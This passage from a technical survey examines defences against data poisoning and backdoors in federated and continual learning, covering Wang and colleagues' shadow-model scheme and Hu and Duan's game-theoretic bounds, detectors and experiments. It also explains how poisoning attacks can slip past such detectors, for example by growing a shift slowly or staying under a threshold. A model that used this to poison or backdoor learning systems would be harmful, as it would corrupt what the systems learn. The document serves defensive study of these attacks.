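Wang and colleagues therefore train two models. The backbone model learns from all clients, including malicious ones, and so contains the backdoor. The shadow model learns only from clients that pass a filter, and the server stops its training early. The server uses the backbone's answer unless it is the label the attacker wants, in which case it uses the shadow model's answer instead. When the attacker's chosen label is unknown, the server can train a separate shadow model for each likely one.

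Early stopping works only if the model learns the main task faster than the backdoor. When 3% of clients were malicious, the model reached 99% accuracy on the main task while the backdoor still succeeded at most 1% of the time. When 25% were malicious, the model learned the backdoor first. The filter is meant to reduce the malicious share enough for early stopping to work. On the handwritten characters, the complete system cut the backdoor's success rate by 95% to 99% and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

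A continual learner couldn't use this system unchanged. The server retrains the shadow model from scratch whenever the data for the suspected label changes enough. Wang and colleagues want good performance on current data only, and they distinguish this goal from continual learning, where the model must also perform well on old data. On split MNIST, a shadow model retrained from scratch on eights and nines would be unable to recognise zeros and ones. The defence also assumes that fewer than half of the clients in any round are malicious, whereas one supplier may provide an entire task in a continual stream.

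### Defence as a game

These defences come with experimental results but little theory that applies to continual learners. Hu and Duan, in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, ask which attacks a defender can provably withstand. They treat poisoning as a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. At task $t$, the attacker adds a change $\eta_t$ to the data, and the learner updates its parameters from $w_{t-1}$ to

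$$w_t=\arg\min_w\;\left\{L_t(w)+\tfrac12\,(w-w_{t-1})^{\top}H_t\,(w-w_{t-1})\right\}.$$

Here $L_t$ is the average loss on the possibly poisoned data. The defender chooses the matrix $H_t$, which determines how strongly the learner resists change in each direction. Small values let the model follow the new data, while an infinite $H_t$ freezes it. Rolling back a rejected task, as Pawlak and colleagues propose, is therefore one of the defender's moves in this game.

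The two players compete over the excess risk $R_t$, the model's total expected loss on clean data from all tasks so far, minus the lowest total that any single model could achieve:

$$\min_{H_t}\,\max_{\eta_t}\;R_t(w_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\lVert\eta_t\rVert^2\le M.$$

The budget $M$ limits the size of each attack. The attacker knows both the current model and the task's data. This version of the game covers damage to overall accuracy but not backdoors, which can leave the loss on clean data almost unchanged.

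Hu and Duan classify attacks in three ways. A frequent attack poisons a number of tasks proportional to the total number, $T$, while an infrequent one poisons a limited number however long the stream gets. An unbounded attack has a budget that grows at least as fast as $T$, while a bounded attack's budget grows more slowly or not at all. A shifted attack moves the average of the data, while a non-shifted attack adds noise that averages to zero.

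| Frequency | Size | Shifts the average? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee is possible |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guarantee is possible |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | Error shrinks to zero with task-to-task verification |
| Frequent | Bounded | No | Error shrinks to zero with robust-feature defence |

### Why some attacks defeat every penalty

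The first two rows of the table come from Theorem 3.1, which the paper proves with a learner that estimates a single number $w^*$. Each task provides one observation, $w^*$ plus some noise that averages to zero, and the attacker adds the same amount $\Delta$ to every observation. The learner moves part of the way from its old estimate to the new observation. If $c_t$ is the weight it gives the old estimate, its average error $m_t$ follows

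$$m_t=c_t\,m_{t-1}+(1-c_t)\,\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m_T=\Delta+(m_0-\Delta)\prod_{t=1}^{T}c_t .$$

The product measures how much influence the starting estimate still has. For any choice of penalty, either the product doesn't shrink to zero, and the learner never fully corrects a bad start even without an attack, or it does, and the learner's error approaches $\Delta$.

Suppose the true value is 5, the learner starts at 0, the attacker adds 2, and $c_t$ is always 0.9. After 50 tasks, the average estimate is 6.96. The learner cannot detect this error, because a true value of 7 with no attack would produce the same data. Similarly, a shift in every batch of road photographs could come from an attacker or from a real change in the weather.

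Noise that averages to zero can also defeat the learner if there is enough of it. Averaging $T$ tasks can reduce the variance of the noise by a factor of at most $T$. With a variance of 100 in each of 100 tasks, the average still has a variance of at least 1. If the attacker raises the variance to 1,000 for a stream of 1,000 tasks, the learner gains nothing from the extra tasks.

The theorem states that problem instances exist in which no regularisation-based method has a convergence guarantee. It doesn't show that frequent poisoning always succeeds, because an operator may face an easier problem or use another kind of method, such as replay with a trusted memory. A model that fails to converge may also still be useful if its error settles at a small $\Delta$.

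In the proof, the attacker poisons every task. If only a tenth of the tasks carried the shift, a learner that averaged all tasks equally would be wrong by $0.1\Delta$, but a defender who could identify the unusual tenth might do better. The proof doesn't cover that case. When every observation has the same shift, though, no method can recover the truth from the data alone, so the defender needs trusted information from outside the stream.

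### Comparing two updates in a row

An infrequent attack leaves most tasks clean, so the defender can look for the exceptions. But a large update may come from a poisoned task or from a clean one that is correcting damage from an earlier attack. A detector that only measures the size of each update could miss an attack and then reject the clean task that would have repaired the damage.

Hu and Duan address this with task-to-task verification, which combines the last two updates so that the model's older history cancels out. The full score uses matrices built from the penalties and the curvature of the loss. For the learner that estimates one number, with a constant $c$, it reduces to

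$$d_t=\frac{\left|(w_t-w_{t-1})-c\,(w_{t-1}-w_{t-2})\right|}{1-c}=|y_t-y_{t-1}|,$$

where $y_t$ is the observation from task $t$, including any poison. The score recovers the difference between the last two tasks' data from the parameters alone.

Suppose the true value is 5 and $c=0.5$. In one case, old poison has left the estimate at 9, and two clean tasks bring it down to 7 and then 6. In the other, the estimate starts at 5, a clean task leaves it there, and a poisoned observation of 7 raises it to 6. The latest update has size 1 in both cases, but the score is 0 during the recovery and 2 after the new attack.

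A high score doesn't show which of the two tasks is poisoned, so the algorithm discards both and returns to the model from before them. If only one was poisoned, the learner loses a clean task. In a run of equally shifted tasks, the check could also miss those after the first, because neighbouring tasks in the run don't differ. An attacker could also avoid detection by increasing the shift a little with every task, though the guarantee doesn't cover attacks this frequent.

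For the proof, Hu and Duan set the threshold so that the probability of any clean task in the stream exceeding it is at most $\epsilon$. They make few assumptions about the noise, so the threshold is very loose. In the one-number example with 100 tasks and $\epsilon=0.05$, it is about 63 times the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise were known to be normally distributed, about 5 standard deviations would be enough, and the paper derives a tighter threshold for noise of that kind.

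Large attacks can therefore go undetected, but their effect fades as the stream gets longer. An undetected attack can have a size of about $\sqrt{T/\epsilon}$, measured in standard deviations of the noise, and a learner that averages all $T$ tasks gives it a weight of only $1/T$. With $K$ attacked tasks, the squared error from the attacks is at most of the order

$$\frac{K^2}{\epsilon\,T}.$$

With $\epsilon=0.05$, the limit on the error in the one-number example is still about 4.5 standard deviations for ten attacks in 100 tasks, and about 0.14 for ten attacks in 100,000 tasks. The theorem guarantees eventual recovery but little protection in a short stream.

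The guarantee also depends on a simplified model in which learning is linear, all tasks share the same correct parameters, the attacker changes only labels, and enough tasks contain information about every parameter. If the tasks differ, their differences add to the score, so a switch from the digits 0 and 1 to 2 and 3 might look like an attack.

### Detection experiments on similar tasks

Hu and Duan tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each divided at random into 100 tasks of 500 images. Successive tasks therefore didn't introduce new groups of classes, as they do in split MNIST. For CIFAR-100, a pretrained network turned each image into 768 numbers, and the learner trained only a final linear layer. For CIFAR-10, the learner trained a small convolutional network from scratch.

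The attacker poisoned ten tasks in each stream. The detector raised an alarm when a score exceeded 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores, instead of using the threshold from the proof. It caught all the attacks on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with the detector stayed close to that of a learner that was never attacked. EWC and iCaRL, which replays stored images, improved more slowly without the detector. Test accuracy alone gave little sign of the CIFAR-100 attacks.

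These attacks were easy to detect, at least on CIFAR-100, where the attacker added 10 to each of the 768 numbers for every image in a poisoned task. An operator could probably have found this shift simply by comparing each batch's average with that of the previous batch. The experiments don't show whether the detector would catch a small number of poisoned samples or an attack designed to stay below its threshold.

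The method in the experiments also differs from the one in the theorem. The attacker changed the images' features, but the proof allows changes only to labels. After an alarm, the researchers restored the model from just before the current task, but the algorithm discards the last two tasks. They also approximated the curvature by its diagonal. Storing the full matrices for the CIFAR-100 linear layer, which has 76,800 weights, would take about 18 billion numbers.

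### Limiting the effect of frequent noise

If the attacker adds noise to nearly every task, rejecting poisoned tasks would leave almost nothing to learn from, so the learner has to train on the noisy data and limit the noise's effect. Ordinary averaging helps when the noise is bounded and averages to zero, but an attacker can direct the noise at the parameters that are easiest to disturb.

Parameters that the data constrains only weakly are the most vulnerable to poisoning. In a model that predicts $y=xw$, an error of 1 in the label changes the best value of $w$ by 0.1 if $x=10$, but by 10 if $x=0.1$.

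Hu and Duan apply this to each independent direction in which the parameters can change. Let $g_j$ be the strength of the task's data in direction $j$, the sum of $x^2$ over the samples in the simple model. Let $s_j$ be the share of the distance that the learner moves from its old value to the one that fits the new data best. An attacker who spends the whole budget $M$ on direction $j$ adds a variance of

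$$\frac{M\,s_j^2}{g_j}.$$

Suppose two directions have strengths of 100 and 1, and the learner moves 10% of the way in both. Noise in the second direction then does 100 times as much damage as noise in the first. If the learner moves only 1% of the way in the second, the damage is equal and the attacker gains nothing by choosing one direction over the other, but the learner also picks up genuine information more slowly in the second direction. At each task, the robust-feature defence finds the best compromise between damage and learning speed, and equalises the damage across the most vulnerable directions, which the paper calls the protected set.

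The paper compares this with a regularisation rule equivalent to EWC that is optimal without an attack. After $T$ tasks, the parts of the two error bounds that depend on the attack budget are

$$\frac{M}{T\left(\sum_j f_j\sqrt{g_j}\right)^2}\quad\text{with the defence,}\qquad \max_j\frac{M}{T g_j}\quad\text{without it.}$$

The sum covers the protected set, and $f_j$ is the share of that set's remaining error in direction $j$. Both expressions shrink in proportion to $1/T$, so the defence improves the constant but not the rate. With strengths of 100 and 1 and the error divided equally between the two directions, the defence reduces this part of the bound by a factor of about 30. If nearly all the remaining error is in the weak direction, the defence gives almost no improvement.

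This comparison holds for a special stationary case in which the protected set and the error shares settle. It also assumes a linear model, tasks whose data varies along the same directions, and an attacker who poisons only the labels, with noise that averages to zero. If the attacker adds even a small constant shift to every task, the comparison no longer applies and the error can settle above zero.

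In simulations with eight parameters and ten tasks, the defence reduced the error faster than the EWC rule. On CIFAR-100, with noise in every task and a budget of 2,000, the defence learned faster than EWC and lost less accuracy. This noise was far smaller than the shifts in the detection experiment, whose squared size was about 38 million per poisoned task.

Replay did worse than EWC against this noise, although it had done better against the ten shifted tasks. Hu and Duan attribute the earlier advantage to clean stored images and the later failure to the lack of a penalty in their version of iCaRL. The memory may also have contributed to the failure, because when the attacker poisons every task, the learner has no clean task to store images from.
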